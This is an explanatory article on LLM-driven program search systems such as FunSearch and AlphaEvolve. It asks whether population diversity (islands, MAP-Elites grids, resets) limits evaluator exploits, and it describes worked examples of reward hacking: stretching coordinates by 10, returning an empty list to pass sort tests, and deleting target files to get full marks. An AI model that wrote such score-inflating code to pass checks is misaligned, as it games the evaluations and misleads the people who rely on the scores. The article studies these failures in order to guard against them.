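# Diversity in population-based program search as a defence against evaluator exploits

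## What is an evaluator exploit in population-based program search?

Population-based program search repeatedly changes some of the programs in a population, tests the results and builds on the versions that score best. The method descends from genetic programming, which mostly relied on random edits, but in newer systems a large language model writes the changes. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced a well-known early example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch produced a set of 512 points on an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any found before. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on whole files of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems.

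Both systems depend on an evaluator, the code that runs a candidate program and scores it. FunSearch's published results took on the order of a million samples from the language model, far more than anyone could read, so the search relies almost entirely on the score. An exploit is a feature of a program that raises its score through a flaw in the evaluator, without doing the intended task better. An honest program is one whose score reflects how well it does the task.

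These systems usually try to keep their populations varied by using separate subpopulations (islands), grids of program types or periodic resets. Their designers added these methods to improve the search. Whether the same variety also limits the damage a flawed evaluator can do is a separate question.

### The search loop

To start a FunSearch run, the user writes an evaluator and an initial program, which may be trivial. The system then runs in a loop.

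1. It draws two programs from the program database, the store of scored programs, with a preference for high scores.
2. It puts both into a prompt, the weaker as version 0 and the stronger as version 1, followed by the empty header of a version 2. The language model, here called the mutation model, fills in the missing body.
3. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs and combines the results into one score, for instance their mean. Programs that run out of time or memory, or that return invalid output, drop out at this point.
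4. The remaining programs enter the database with their scores, and later rounds can draw them in turn.

AlphaEvolve follows the same loop. In a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, FunSearch evolves up to 10 or 20 lines of code and uses millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve evolves up to hundreds of lines and can work with thousands of samples.

Many systems that follow AlphaEvolve's pattern also separate the parent, which is the program to change, from inspiration programs, which the mutation model is given only as examples. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a design in which each prompt contains the parent, some top programs and a random sample of the rest, all with their scores. The model usually replies with an edit rather than a complete program. In the format that *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes, the reply specifies which lines of the parent to replace and what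 to replace them with, and a parser applies the change to make the child.

A child keeps every line of its parent that the edit leaves alone. If one of those lines raises the score through a flaw in the evaluator, it passes down the lineage (a program together with its chain of ancestors and descendants) without the mutation model having to generate it again. A child that loses the line scores worse, so it rarely becomes a parent.

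### Four points in a square

To illustrate the definitions, suppose the task is to place four points in a square of side 1 so that the smallest distance between any two of them is as large as possible. A candidate program returns four pairs of coordinates, and the evaluator computes the six distances and reports the smallest.

The best honest score is 1, achieved by placing the points at the corners. Georgiev and colleagues cite the fact needed to prove this, which is that among any four distinct points in the plane, the largest distance is at least √2 times the smallest. The unit square's diagonal has length √2, so no two points in the square are farther apart than that, and the smallest distance cannot exceed 1.

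Suppose the evaluator doesn't check that the points lie in the square. A program can then add a line that multiplies its output by 10 before returning it. The cor
points move to (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), and the score rises from 1 to 10. The extra line is an exploit because it raises the score without improving the placement.

Honesty in this sense is independent of quality, so a clumsy program that leaves two points only 0.3 apart is honest if it receives 0.3. With the extra line, it receives 3 and outranks every possible honest program for the task, as does any other program that has the line and a true score above 0.1. A second multiplication by 10 raises the score tenfold again, and since there is no ceiling, a poor layout stretched by 100 will beat a perfect layout stretched by 10. Selection still works, but it now rewards stretching far more than placing points well.

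The example is simpler than real tasks, but similar to them. In circle packing, a common test problem, a program has to fit circles into a container without overlaps and maximize the sum of their radii. Many of the rejected programs in *SpecEvo* (2026) enlarge the radii, or rescale a finished layout to fill the container, and return the result without measuring the distances again. This is almost the same as the example's multiplication by 10, and in circle packing the evaluator's overlap check catches it.

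Georgiev and colleagues built similar checks into their geometry problems. In one problem, which asks for points in a fixed region, they moved any point that fell outside back onto the boundary. The same repair in the four-points task would move the stretched corners back to their original positions, which score 1, so the extra line would not raise the score. In a problem about packing squares into a square, they gave every invalid layout a score of minus infinity.

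### Exploits that travel and exploits that do not

Multiplying by 10 is a general exploit. A small edit can add it to almost any program, however that program arrived at its four points.

A similar exploit occurred in GenProg, a genetic-programming system that repairs faulty software and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, with tests that measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Almost any sorting program could take the same shortcut, however it works inside.

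A family-specific exploit works only for programs built in one particular way. Suppose someone repairs the four-points evaluator so that it checks the square, but makes a new mistake. Some programs end in a numerical optimiser, a routine that makes small shifts to the points until no shift improves the distance. Such routines allow constraints to be violated by up to a set tolerance. The evaluator reads that tolerance from the optimiser's report and lets the points overshoot the square by the same amount. A program that sets its tolerance to 0.05 can push each corner outwards by 0.05 along both axes and score 1.10. A program that writes down the corners directly has no optimiser report, so it gets no allowance and stays at 1. To score higher, it would have to be built differently, or the mutation model would have to be able to forge the report.

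Programs of the required kind are fairly common. For example, the evolved circle-packing program in *EvoAlloc* (2026) tries several starting layouts, improves each with annealing and gradient steps, and finally maximises the radii for the centres it has found.

Tolerances in real evaluators tend to be much smaller, and they usually apply to every program alike. For its main circle-packing run, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) used a checking script from OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, that lets constraints slip by one part in a million. The resulting layout of 26 circles became exactly valid once each radius shrank by 0.00000001. This reduced the total of about 2.636 by only 0.00000026, so the slack had added almost nothing, though it could still decide between two records that differ in the seventh decimal place. A program could also use a uniform slack on any finished packing,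 by adding one line that enlarges every circle slightly. By the definitions above, the slack would therefore allow a general exploit, though a very small one.

### Lucky scores

If the evaluator is noisy, a program can score higher than it deserves by chance, without exploiting the evaluator. *EvoAlloc* includes tasks with and without this noise. Its circle-packing evaluator is deterministic and uses no language model, unlike its evaluator for a task in which the evolved programs are scaffolds around a language model.

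A lucky score can look very much like an exploit, because the search picks the highest score from many attempts. Suppose a thousand programs all have a true score of 0.9 on the four-points task, and the evaluator adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the thousand measured scores will on average be near 1.06, which is above the maximum the task permits.

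Running both programs again distinguishes luck from an exploit. The lucky program's score should move back towards 0.9, while the program that multiplies by 10 scores 10 times its true value on every run. Children inherit the extra line but not the favourable error. In a borderline case, the evaluator runs each program several times and keeps the best result, so a program can raise its score by making its output more erratic. This works through chance, but it counts as an exploit because children inherit the feature and it reliably raises scores.

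### Filling the population and winning the prize

An exploit can dominate a search by filling the population, as the descendants or copies of one program displace the others. This is called takeover. An exploit can also dominate when it is present only in the program that the system returns as its answer.

How quickly takeover threatens depends on how steeply selection favours high scores. FunSearch groups programs with identical results into clusters and draws cluster *i*, with score *s<sub>i</sub>*, with probability

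*P<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

where *T* is a temperature, and a lower temperature favours the top scores more strongly. Take 99 honest clusters with a score of 1 and a single cluster with a score of 10. At *T* = 1 the single cluster supplies about 98.8 per cent of all draws, and its offspring will soon crowd the database. If the single cluster has the optimiser's exploit and a score of 1.10, it supplies only 1.1 per cent, hardly more than an equal share. Lower the temperature to 0.02 and its share goes up to 60 per cent. (The temperatures are for illustration and are not FunSearch's settings.) A large exploit takes over under almost any selection rule that favours high scores, then, while a small one needs strict selection.

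A single exploiting program is enough to corrupt the returned answer. If nine of ten separate subpopulations contain no exploits, there has been no takeover, and most of the computing effort still goes into placing points well. But the highest score in the database is 10, and it belongs to a program with the extra line. A FunSearch user can retrieve the highest-scoring programs so far at any time. In the circle-packing specification that *HarnessTTT* (2026) prints, the system submits the best-scoring program automatically, so no user has the chance to look at the runner-up.

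A method can therefore prevent takeover and still return an exploit. The legitimate programs in the other nine subpopulations are useful only if a person or procedure has another way to tell them from the exploit, such as a held-out check (a test the search never used for selection).

### Two rival claims

Diversity can defend against exploits because a program can displace only the programs it competes with. If lineages develop separately, an exploit in one leaves the programs that don't use it in place in the others, where they continue to improve at the real task. When somebody notices the flaw, the search can go back to those programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give a related argument for islands, which they compare to several small experiments run in parallel. If one experiment gets stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, the other islands offer a way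 out.

Like a local optimum, an exploit draws a whole population to one place. But an experiment stuck at a local optimum eventually falls behind its rivals in score, whereas an experiment with an exploit moves ahead of them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue for islands as a means of exploration, not as protection against a faulty evaluator.

The opposing claim is that every lineage will eventually find the exploit independently, because they all use the same evaluator and its flaw rewards the same edit in each of them. Separation would then only multiply the chances of discovery. Whether this happens depends on how rare the edit is. Suppose ten lineages produce 100,000 variants each. An edit that turns up once in 10,000 variants will appear about ten times in every lineage. One that turns up once in a million will appear about once in the whole search, so most lineages will never produce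 it.

Sometimes the evaluator connects the lineages more directly. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which evolved programs earned points for matching target outputs kept in text files. Perfect scores suddenly appeared throughout the population, although the programs were still plainly broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave every program full marks. Breeding the lineages separately would not have helped, because the damage was in the evaluator that all the programs used.

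Lehman (2019) observes in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that experimenters usually encounter evaluator exploits while they are still adjusting a set-up, patch the scoring function by trial and error, and leave the episode out of the paper. He discusses better scoring functions and human judgement during the search as remedies, but not diversity. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning and argues that large pretrained models have not eliminated these failures and can make them worse.

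Both claims can be right about different exploits. The case for diversity is stronger when an exploit is family-specific, as long as other kinds of program survive that can't use the flaw. When an exploit is general, the case depends on how rarely the mutation model writes the edit unprompted and how rarely programs containing it move between lineages.

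## How do FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their successors keep a population diverse?

A single population tends to collapse onto one good program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how parent selection can converge early around a high-scoring solution and leave other promising regions unexplored. To prevent this, designers add rules to the program database. These rules determine which programs compete, which ones the mutation model is given as examples, and when a program can move to another part of the population, so they also determine how far an exploit can spread.

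FunSearch divides its population into islands that evolve separately. MAP-Elites, an older algorithm, sorts programs into a grid by their measured properties and keeps the best program in each cell. AlphaEvolve and many of the systems modelled on it combine the two.

### FunSearch's islands

FunSearch has ten islands, each of which starts with a copy of the user's initial program. The islands diverge because FunSearch draws programs from the database at random and the language model's replies are also random. With the settings that Romera-Paredes and colleagues list, one round runs as follows.

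1. The database picks one of the ten islands at random, each with the same probability.
2. It draws two clusters of programs from that island, favouring clusters with high scores.
3. It draws one program from each cluster, with a mild preference for short programs.
4. The mutation model writes four new versions from the two programs, and the valid ones join the same island.

Both examples come from one island and the offspring go back to it, so no code crosses between islands in an ordinary round. Because step 1 draws each island with equal probability, the worst island gets a tenth of the computing effort, the same as the best.

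### Clusters, temperature and length

A cluster holds all the programs on an island that have the same scores as each other on every test input. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call a program's list of scores its signature. Suppose the task is to build large cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line) in three, four and five dimensions. A program that builds sets of 9, 20 and 40 points has the signature (9, 20, 40). A program that builds a set of only 18 points in four dimensions, but matches the first program in the other two, has the signature (9, 18, 40) and goes into a different cluster.

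Clusters stop a behaviour from being sampled more often just because many programs share it. If 999 programs have one signature and one program has another, an equal draw over programs would pick the lone program, on average, once in a thousand draws. FunSearch draws a cluster first, and the odds depend only on the clusters' scores, not on how many programs each contains.

A cluster's score summarises its signature, and the choice of summary can strongly affect which cluster is drawn. The released code uses the score on the last input, which is 40 for both clusters in the example, so the lone program's cluster is as likely to be drawn as the other. The paper mentions the mean as another option. The means are 23 and about 22.3, and at FunSearch's starting temperature this gap makes the first cluster nearly 800 times as likely to be drawn as the second.

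Differences in score count for more when the temperature *T* is low, and FunSearch lowers the temperature as an island fills up:

*T* = *T*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − (*n* mod *N*)/*N*),

where *n* is the number of programs on the island, *T*<sub>0</sub> is 0.1 and *N* is 30,000. The temperature falls steadily from 0.1 towards zero while the island collects its first 30,000 programs, then jumps back to 0.1 and starts to fall again.

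If two clusters from the four-points task score 1.0 and 0.9, the better one is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn on a nearly empty island, 7.4 times as likely at 15,000 programs, and about 22,000 times as likely at 27,000 programs. The search therefore goes from fairly broad to very narrow over each cycle.

When scores are whole numbers, such as the size of a cap set, two clusters with different scores differ by at least one point. At a temperature of 0.1, a one-point lead makes the better cluster about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn. So from the start of the search, almost every draw goes to the clusters with the top score on their island, and any variety in the prompts has to come from clusters that tie for the top score but differ on other inputs.

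The released code also draws the cluster for each example independently, so both examples in a prompt can come from the same one. If one cluster has a 90 per cent chance of being drawn, 81 per cent of prompts will contain two programs from it.

Once it has chosen a cluster, FunSearch favours the shorter programs in it. In the released code, a program of length *L* gets the weight

exp(−(*L* − *L*<sub>min</sub>)/*L*<sub>max</sub>),

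where *L*<sub>min</sub> and *L*<sub>max</sub> are the lengths of the shortest and longest programs in the cluster. If a cluster contains one program of 200 characters and one of 400, the shorter one is drawn about 62 per cent of the time. No program's weight can fall below about 0.37 of the shortest program's weight, so length alone never excludes a program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the bias towards concise programs helps FunSearch handle large problem instances, and they also found its programs easier to read than lists of numbers.

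### The four-hour reset

Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by the score of their best program and empties the bottom five. For each emptied island, it picks one of the five surviving islands at random and copies over only that island's best program, choosing the oldest if several tie. The restarted island contains a single program, so its temperature returns to the top of the range.

Suppose the best scores on the ten islands are 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.70. The island with 0.92 loses all its programs, although it is only 0.01 behind a survivor. The island with 0.93 keeps all its programs and is as likely as the leader to seed an empty island. Choosing the seeding island at random slows the spread of the single best program. FunSearch makes this choice separately for each empty island, so one survivor can seed several. On average, between three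 and four of the five survivors seed at least one.

In FunSearch, programs move between islands only through resets. A reset copies very few programs, but each copy becomes the ancestor of every program that later evolves on its new island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the reset as a way to end experiments that are stuck and give promising ones more time. FunSearch ranks islands by the evaluator's scores, so an island that leads because of an exploit also counts as promising.

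Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that reproducing one of their experiments, with two million samples from the open StarCoder model, would take two days. With resets every four hours, that is roughly 170,000 samples between resets, or 17,000 per island. Some samples are invalid and never enter the database, so an island that has just restarted will reach the next reset with fewer than 17,000 programs and a temperature still above 0.04.

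The same algorithm can behave differently with other settings. CodePDE, a project in which language models write solvers for differential equations, uses an adapted copy of FunSearch's database in *program_database.py*. It has four islands, hourly resets and a temperature period of 5 instead of 30,000. The temperature therefore runs through 0.1, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 and starts again after every fifth program, so an island never has a long phase of narrow sampling. The reset routine also refers to a program template that the adapted database no longer stores, so the first reset would raise an error. A system's code can therefore include a reset that its runs never used.

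### MAP-Elites

FunSearch's islands separate programs by ancestry, regardless of what the programs look like. MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), an algorithm Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, separates them by type instead.

The user chooses one or more descriptors, which are measured properties such as a program's length, and divides the range of each into bins. Each combination of bins is a cell, or niche, in a grid and holds at most one program. The algorithm places one or more starting programs in the grid, then repeats five steps.

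1. Choose an elite, meaning the program that currently occupies a cell.
2. Vary it. In the systems discussed here, a language model does this by writing a changed version.
3. Run the evaluator on the new program to get its score.
4. Compute the new program's descriptors and find the cell they point to.
5. If the cell is empty, put the new program in it. If the cell is occupied, replace the occupant only if the newcomer has a strictly higher score. Otherwise, discard the newcomer.

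Suppose the four-points task has a grid with two cells, one for programs under 500 characters and one for longer programs. A program with 300 characters and a score of 0.8 fills the short cell. Its first child has 320 characters and scores 0.7, so the search discards it and keeps the parent. A second child also scores 0.7, but it survives because it has 900 characters and the long cell is empty. A third child, with 350 characters and a score of 0.9, then replaces the original program.

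Researchers often summarize the state of a grid with the quality-diversity score, or QD-score. *GAE* (2026), which builds on OpenEvolve, gives it as

QD(*A*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *f*(*A*[*c*]),

where *A*[*c*] is the program in cell *c*, *f* is its score, and the sum runs over the occupied cells. In the example, the QD-score begins at 0.8, rises to 1.5 when the long program arrives, and reaches 1.6 with the final replacement. *GAE* notes that the strict replacement rule guarantees that the QD-score never falls. This is true as long as scores are not negative. FunSearch's bin-packing evaluator, for example, returns minus the number of bins used, and with scores like these a program that fills an empty cell lowers the sum.

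The rule for choosing a parent in step 1 can vary. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), which applied OpenEvolve to a problem in combinatorics, drew parents at random from the grid. If the draw gives every cell the same chance and 100 cells are occupied, each elite is the parent in 1 per cent of rounds, whether its score is 1.1 or 10. FunSearch's draw depends strongly on that difference. (A related method, novelty search, rewards programs for being different and ignores their scores.)

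The number of cells grows quickly with the number of descriptors. With ten bins each, two descriptors make 100 cells and six make a million, most of which would stay empty in a search that evaluates a few thousand programs. One variant avoids this by scattering a fixed number of reference points through the space of descriptors and assigning each program to the nearest one. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared this variant with a regular grid and with a plain population of limited size, which admits a new program only if it scores higher than the worst member, and reported that the variant had the best mean score.

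### What AlphaEvolve's designers disclose

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the system's population in a few lines. The database has to balance improving the best programs against keeping enough variety to explore the whole search space, and its algorithm is "inspired by a combination" of MAP-Elites and island-based population models.

This account of the database doesn't specify the number of islands, the descriptors, the number of bins, the rule for choosing parents, whether programs migrate between islands or whether weak islands are reset. *ThetaEvolve* also notes that the AlphaEvolve paper gives no further details. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes both AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve as periodically moving top-scoring solutions between islands, but Novikov and colleagues don't mention this in their description of AlphaEvolve's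 database.

AlphaEvolve also gets variety from its language models and prompts. It uses a fast model that produces many candidates and a stronger one that occasionally contributes better suggestions. Users can write several versions of a passage in the prompt, and the system picks one at random.

AlphaEvolve can also optimise several scores at once, and Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves the results even when the user cares about only one score. They suggest, without having tested it, that programs that excel by different measures tend to have different structures, so showing the language model a mixture of them leads to more varied proposals.

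So little has been published about the original that anyone studying how an exploit would spread through such a population has to look mainly at the open systems that followed.

### A grid on every island

OpenEvolve gives each island its own grid. According to *ThetaEvolve*, which uses OpenEvolve's database, a new program joins its parent's island unless the system explicitly triggers a switch. The program's descriptors, such as its complexity and its difference from other programs, determine its cell in that island's grid. If the cell is occupied, the program with the higher combined score stays.

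A program therefore competes directly only with programs of the same type on the same island. If a new elite displaces a short, simple program on one island, a similar program can survive in the corresponding cell on another island. Five islands with ten bins on each of two axes would give 500 cells.

The separation is incomplete because OpenEvolve also keeps an archive of the top-performing programs from all islands and draws on it when building on the best results so far. *GAE* adds that each prompt contains the parent and a separately drawn set of top elites. High-scoring programs are therefore used more often than they would be with the grid alone.

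*RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for document retrieval, describes a similar design in more detail. Each island has a square grid whose axes are code length and edit distance from the rest of the population. Edit distance is the number of small changes, such as inserting or deleting a character, needed to turn one text into another. The same program could therefore fall into a different cell later in the run, when the rest of the population has changed.

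At regular intervals, a fixed share of the best programs on each island migrates to the adjacent islands. Each program can migrate only once, which prevents the system from filling up with duplicates. A lineage can spread further only if it produces a descendant that ranks among the top programs on its new island.

Suppose five islands form a ring, and the best programs on each migrate to both neighbours every five generations. No island is more than two steps from any other, so a successful lineage could reach all five by the second migration, after ten generations.

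RankEvolve's migrants join the programs already on an island, whereas FunSearch's reset first removes all of the island's programs. Migration also spreads the best programs faster, because they move to neighbouring islands at every migration, while the best program on a FunSearch island moves only if that island survives a reset and the random draw picks it.

DeepEvolve, described in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), uses a much smaller population and searches for background information before it writes code. By default, it keeps at most 25 programs on five islands and copies the best program on each island to the neighbouring ones. In 70 per cent of rounds, the parent is the best program on the current island. Each prompt also includes five inspiration programs from an archive of ten, always including the current best program. In such a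 small population, the best program influences nearly every program written after it.

DeepEvolve uses performance as a descriptor, along with complexity and diversity. On a grid with a performance axis, weak programs don't compete with strong ones for the same cells, so a few can survive as examples of other approaches.

### ShinkaEvolve's filter for near-duplicates

The designs above score a program before keeping or discarding it. *ShinkaEvolve* adds a check before scoring, because a language model often proposes near-copies of existing programs, and running those wastes evaluations.

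The check uses an embedding model, which turns code into a list of numbers so that similar pieces of code get similar lists. ShinkaEvolve embeds the part of the new program that the language model was free to change, then computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and that of each program on the island. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. If the highest similarity is at or below a threshold, such as 0.95, the new program goes to the evaluator. Otherwise, a language model assesses whether the program is meaningfully different, and ShinkaEvolve rejects it if it isn't.

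The second stage exists because small changes to code can have large effects. In the four-points task, adding the line that multiplies every coordinate by 10 changes very little of the text, so the new program might well exceed the similarity threshold. The language model's assessment of that line would then determine whether the program reaches the evaluator. The same would apply to a legitimate improvement that changes a single constant.

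ShinkaEvolve also has islands, which all start from the same initial program. It picks an island uniformly at random and draws the parent from it. Programs occasionally migrate between islands, but the best program on each island must stay, which helps keep the islands distinct. In DeepEvolve, by contrast, the best program is the one that migrates. ShinkaEvolve's restriction applies only to the top program, so a close relative with a slightly lower score can still migrate.

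*ShinkaEvolve* describes several rules for choosing parents, all of which depend less on the size of a lead than FunSearch's does. One rule ranks the programs on an island by score and gives the program with rank *r* a probability proportional to *r*<sup>−α</sup>. When α is 0, every program has the same chance, and as α grows, selection concentrates on the best program. If α is 1 and the island has 100 programs, the top program is the parent about 19 per cent of the time. An exploit in first place therefore has the same chance whether it scores 1.10 or 10. Under FunSearch's formula at a temperature of 1, the chances in the earlier example were 1.1 and 98.8 per cent.

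A different rule combines performance with the number of children a program already has. Its weight is

*w* = σ(λ(*F* − *F*<sub>med</sub>)) × 1/(1 + *N*),

where *F* is the program's score, *F*<sub>med</sub> is the median score, λ sets how strongly the score counts, and *N* is the number of children. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the median. With equal numbers of children, even an enormous score can make a program at most twice as likely to be drawn as the median program. After nine children, its weight is a tenth of what it was at the start. This limits how often a single program can be the parent, but its children begin with no children of their own and may have equally high scores, so the lineage can continue to grow.

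### What counts as a different program

Code length, edit distance and embedding similarity describe a program's text, while FunSearch's signature describes the program's behaviour, as far as the evaluator measures it. Two programs can therefore be similar by either kind of measure and different by the other.

If a programmer renames all the variables in a program and adds a long passage of redundant code, the output and therefore the signature stay the same, so FunSearch places both versions in one cluster. A grid based on code length and edit distance could place them in separate cells and keep both as different types. Some of the variety in such a grid may therefore be only in how the code is written.

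The extra line in the four-points task has the opposite effect. Adding it to a 300-character program barely changes the length or the text, so a grid based on text would probably put the two versions in the same cell or in nearby ones. FunSearch would put them in different clusters, because one scores ten times as high as the other.

FunSearch's signature, however, is computed from the evaluator's scores, so it shares the evaluator's flaws. A program that exploits the evaluator gets scores that no legitimate program gets, so the database treats it as a new kind of behaviour. DeepEvolve's performance axis has the same weakness. A descriptor that measured the output directly, such as the width of the region the four points cover, would record the stretching. OpenEvolve allows descriptors like this because users can define their own features. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*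 gives code complexity and measures of difficulty as examples of such features.

The table compares the main designs. Of those with published rules, only FunSearch empties whole islands on a schedule. The others remove programs one at a time, when a better one arrives or the population reaches its limit.

| System and source | What makes programs different | Code or behaviour | How programs move between islands | What is discarded |
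|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, in Romera-Paredes and colleagues | Scores on each test input | Behaviour, as scored by the evaluator | The best program of a random surviving island seeds each emptied one | All programs on the weaker half of the islands, every four hours |
| AlphaEvolve, in Novikov and colleagues | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenEvolve, in *ThetaEvolve* | User-defined features, such as complexity and diversity | Usually code, but users can add behaviour | Top scorers migrate periodically | A cell's occupant, when a higher-scoring program arrives |
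| RankEvolve, in *RankEvolve* | Code length and edit distance | Code | A share of the best programs goes to adjacent islands, and no program migrates twice | A cell's occupant, when a higher-scoring program arrives |
| DeepEvolve, in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* | Performance, code length and edit distance | Code, plus the evaluator's score | The best program goes to neighbouring islands | Programs beyond the limit of 25 |
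| ShinkaEvolve, in *ShinkaEvolve* | Embedding similarity, then a language model's assessment | Code | Occasional migration, except for each island's best program | Near-duplicates before scoring, and programs beyond the archive's fixed size |

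## Do these populations stay diverse, and does diversity improve the search?

An honest lineage is a useful alternative to an exploit only if it differs from the lineage that has the exploit. Ten islands of near-copies of one program offer no more to fall back on than a single island. Whether islands and grids can contain an exploit therefore depends partly on whether they keep programs different in practice. Their effect on scores also matters, because designers have little reason to keep islands and grids that don't improve the search.

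The studies in this section measure score or variety, neither of which shows resistance to exploits. None of them planted a flaw in an evaluator to test whether diversity would limit the damage.

### Populations that converge anyway

*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) describes a system for improving algorithms in cosmology that has most of the usual mechanisms for maintaining diversity. By default it has five islands, a grid whose axes are code length, code difference and performance, and a separate archive of top programs. During development, the population still converged too early when the search favoured high-scoring programs too strongly, and it kept refining minor variations of one mediocre solution. When the search explored too much, the model wasted the budget on programs that were invalid or obviously worse.

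Islands may not prevent this, partly because programs migrate between them. Every five generations, MadEvolve copies the best tenth of each island's programs to the next island in a ring, so a successful lineage can reach all five islands within 20 generations. The four runs that Li and colleagues report lasted between 233 and 1,165 generations, so even the shortest was more than ten times that long.

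The language model can also narrow the search on its own. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, ran more than 200 experiments of 1,000 steps each and found that models tend to propose ideas similar to those already in the prompt, even when those ideas have failed. In one task, recovering an equation of motion from data, runs that didn't find a good solution in the first few iterations were unlikely to find one later. Yan and colleagues suspect that the summaries of earlier experiments in the prompt cause this. FunSearch's prompts contain two programs and no record of failures, so it should be less prone to this problem.

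In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed their EvoTrace dataset, which contains 121 runs of 100 iterations each from four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The runs used five language models and covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems. In the median run, about 30 per cent of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five iterations before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. A program that restores a deleted line differs from its parent but may be more similar to an earlier ancestor.

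Differences in text are also a poor guide to differences in approach because a single prompt can produce many different programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost never matched the original exactly, but they typically recovered about three quarters of its score. A database can therefore hold hundreds of distinct programs without holding many distinct ideas.

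Most of the variety that does exist contributes nothing to the final answer. The chain of parents from the best program back to the start had a median length of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. The remaining iterations mostly went into dead-end branches. Those branches are wasted effort if the best program earned its score legitimately, but if it exploits the evaluator, an alternative would have to come from them.

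### Removing islands and grids

The earliest test of islands in these systems is in FunSearch's supplementary material from 2023. Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for a full-sized symmetric admissible set, a combinatorial object that helps mathematicians construct large cap sets. They ran each version of the system five times and generated up to about 2.5 million programs per run. The complete system found a full-sized set in two of its five runs. A version with a single island found large sets but never a full-sized one. (A version that showed the model one program instead of two succeeded once.)

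The difference is small. If islands made no difference and two of the ten runs succeeded by luck, both successes would be in the complete system's runs 22 per cent of the time. The single-island version also had no other island to restart from, so the comparison can't separate the effect of islands from that of resets. That version still had some variety because it kept FunSearch's clusters.

Success can be so rare that five runs are too few to learn much from. Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the record cap set of 512 points, and at that rate, all five runs would fail about 87 per cent of the time.

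*AdaEvolve* (2026) compares fixed numbers of islands with a system, also called AdaEvolve, that adds islands during the search. The system tracks each island's recent improvement and, when all of them have stalled, starts a new island from a randomly chosen stored program. The comparison covers two tasks, circle packing and designing a filter for a noisy signal. The figures are means and standard deviations over three runs, and each run in the main experiments had 100 iterations.

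| Version | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Islands created when progress stalls | 2.629 ± 0.003 | 0.718 ± 0.019 |
| Two fixed islands | 2.619 ± 0.007 | 0.551 ± 0.024 |
| Five fixed islands | 2.589 ± 0.018 | 0.609 ± 0.081 |
| No new tactics from a separate model | 2.521 ± 0.028 | 0.548 ± 0.011 |

Two islands did better than five on circle packing but worse on signal processing, so the table doesn't support the claim that more islands are generally better. The circle packing differences are also small, with the two scores 0.4 and 1.5 per cent below the full system's.

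The large gap on signal processing is less certain than it looks. In the main results, 0.718 is the best of three runs with GPT-5, and the mean is 0.698. *AdaEvolve* also describes a run that reached 0.718 without creating any new islands, because scores were still improving, so creating islands can't explain that run's result.

In both tasks, the largest loss came from removing a step in which a separate language model proposes new tactics when the search stalls. These new tactics seem to have mattered more than how the system divided its population. The comparison has no single-island version, so it is evidence about how many islands to use and when to add them, not about whether islands help at all.

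### OpenEvolve, rebuilt one component at a time

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, took a more systematic approach. A harness is the set of rules around the language model that decide which programs it works on next. They began with the simplest one, in which the model always writes variants of the best program so far. They then moved towards OpenEvolve in steps:

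1. They let several top programs serve as parents instead of one.
2. They occasionally drew a parent at random from the whole history.
3. They ran more rounds with fewer variants in each.
4. They added inspiration programs and a MAP-Elites grid to keep those varied.
5. They divided the search into islands.

Gupta and colleagues tested four open models, with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, on three mathematical tasks. One task was circle packing and another concerned a mathematical inequality. The third was the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. For each of the twelve pairs of model and task, they ran each of 30 harnesses five times, and the simplest harness 30 or 100 times as a baseline. Each run produced 1,600 programs with the two smallest models, 320 with the next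 and 160 with the largest.

Each comparison with the baseline uses the best of a harness's five runs on each pair and the best of five randomly drawn baseline runs. The harness's score is how often it wins on at least seven of the twelve pairs. A harness exactly as good as the baseline would average about 0.39, if ties are rare. The complete OpenEvolve recipe scored 0.033, the lowest of all. The highest score, 0.914, went to a harness that uses the best program as the parent 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks any earlier program at random.

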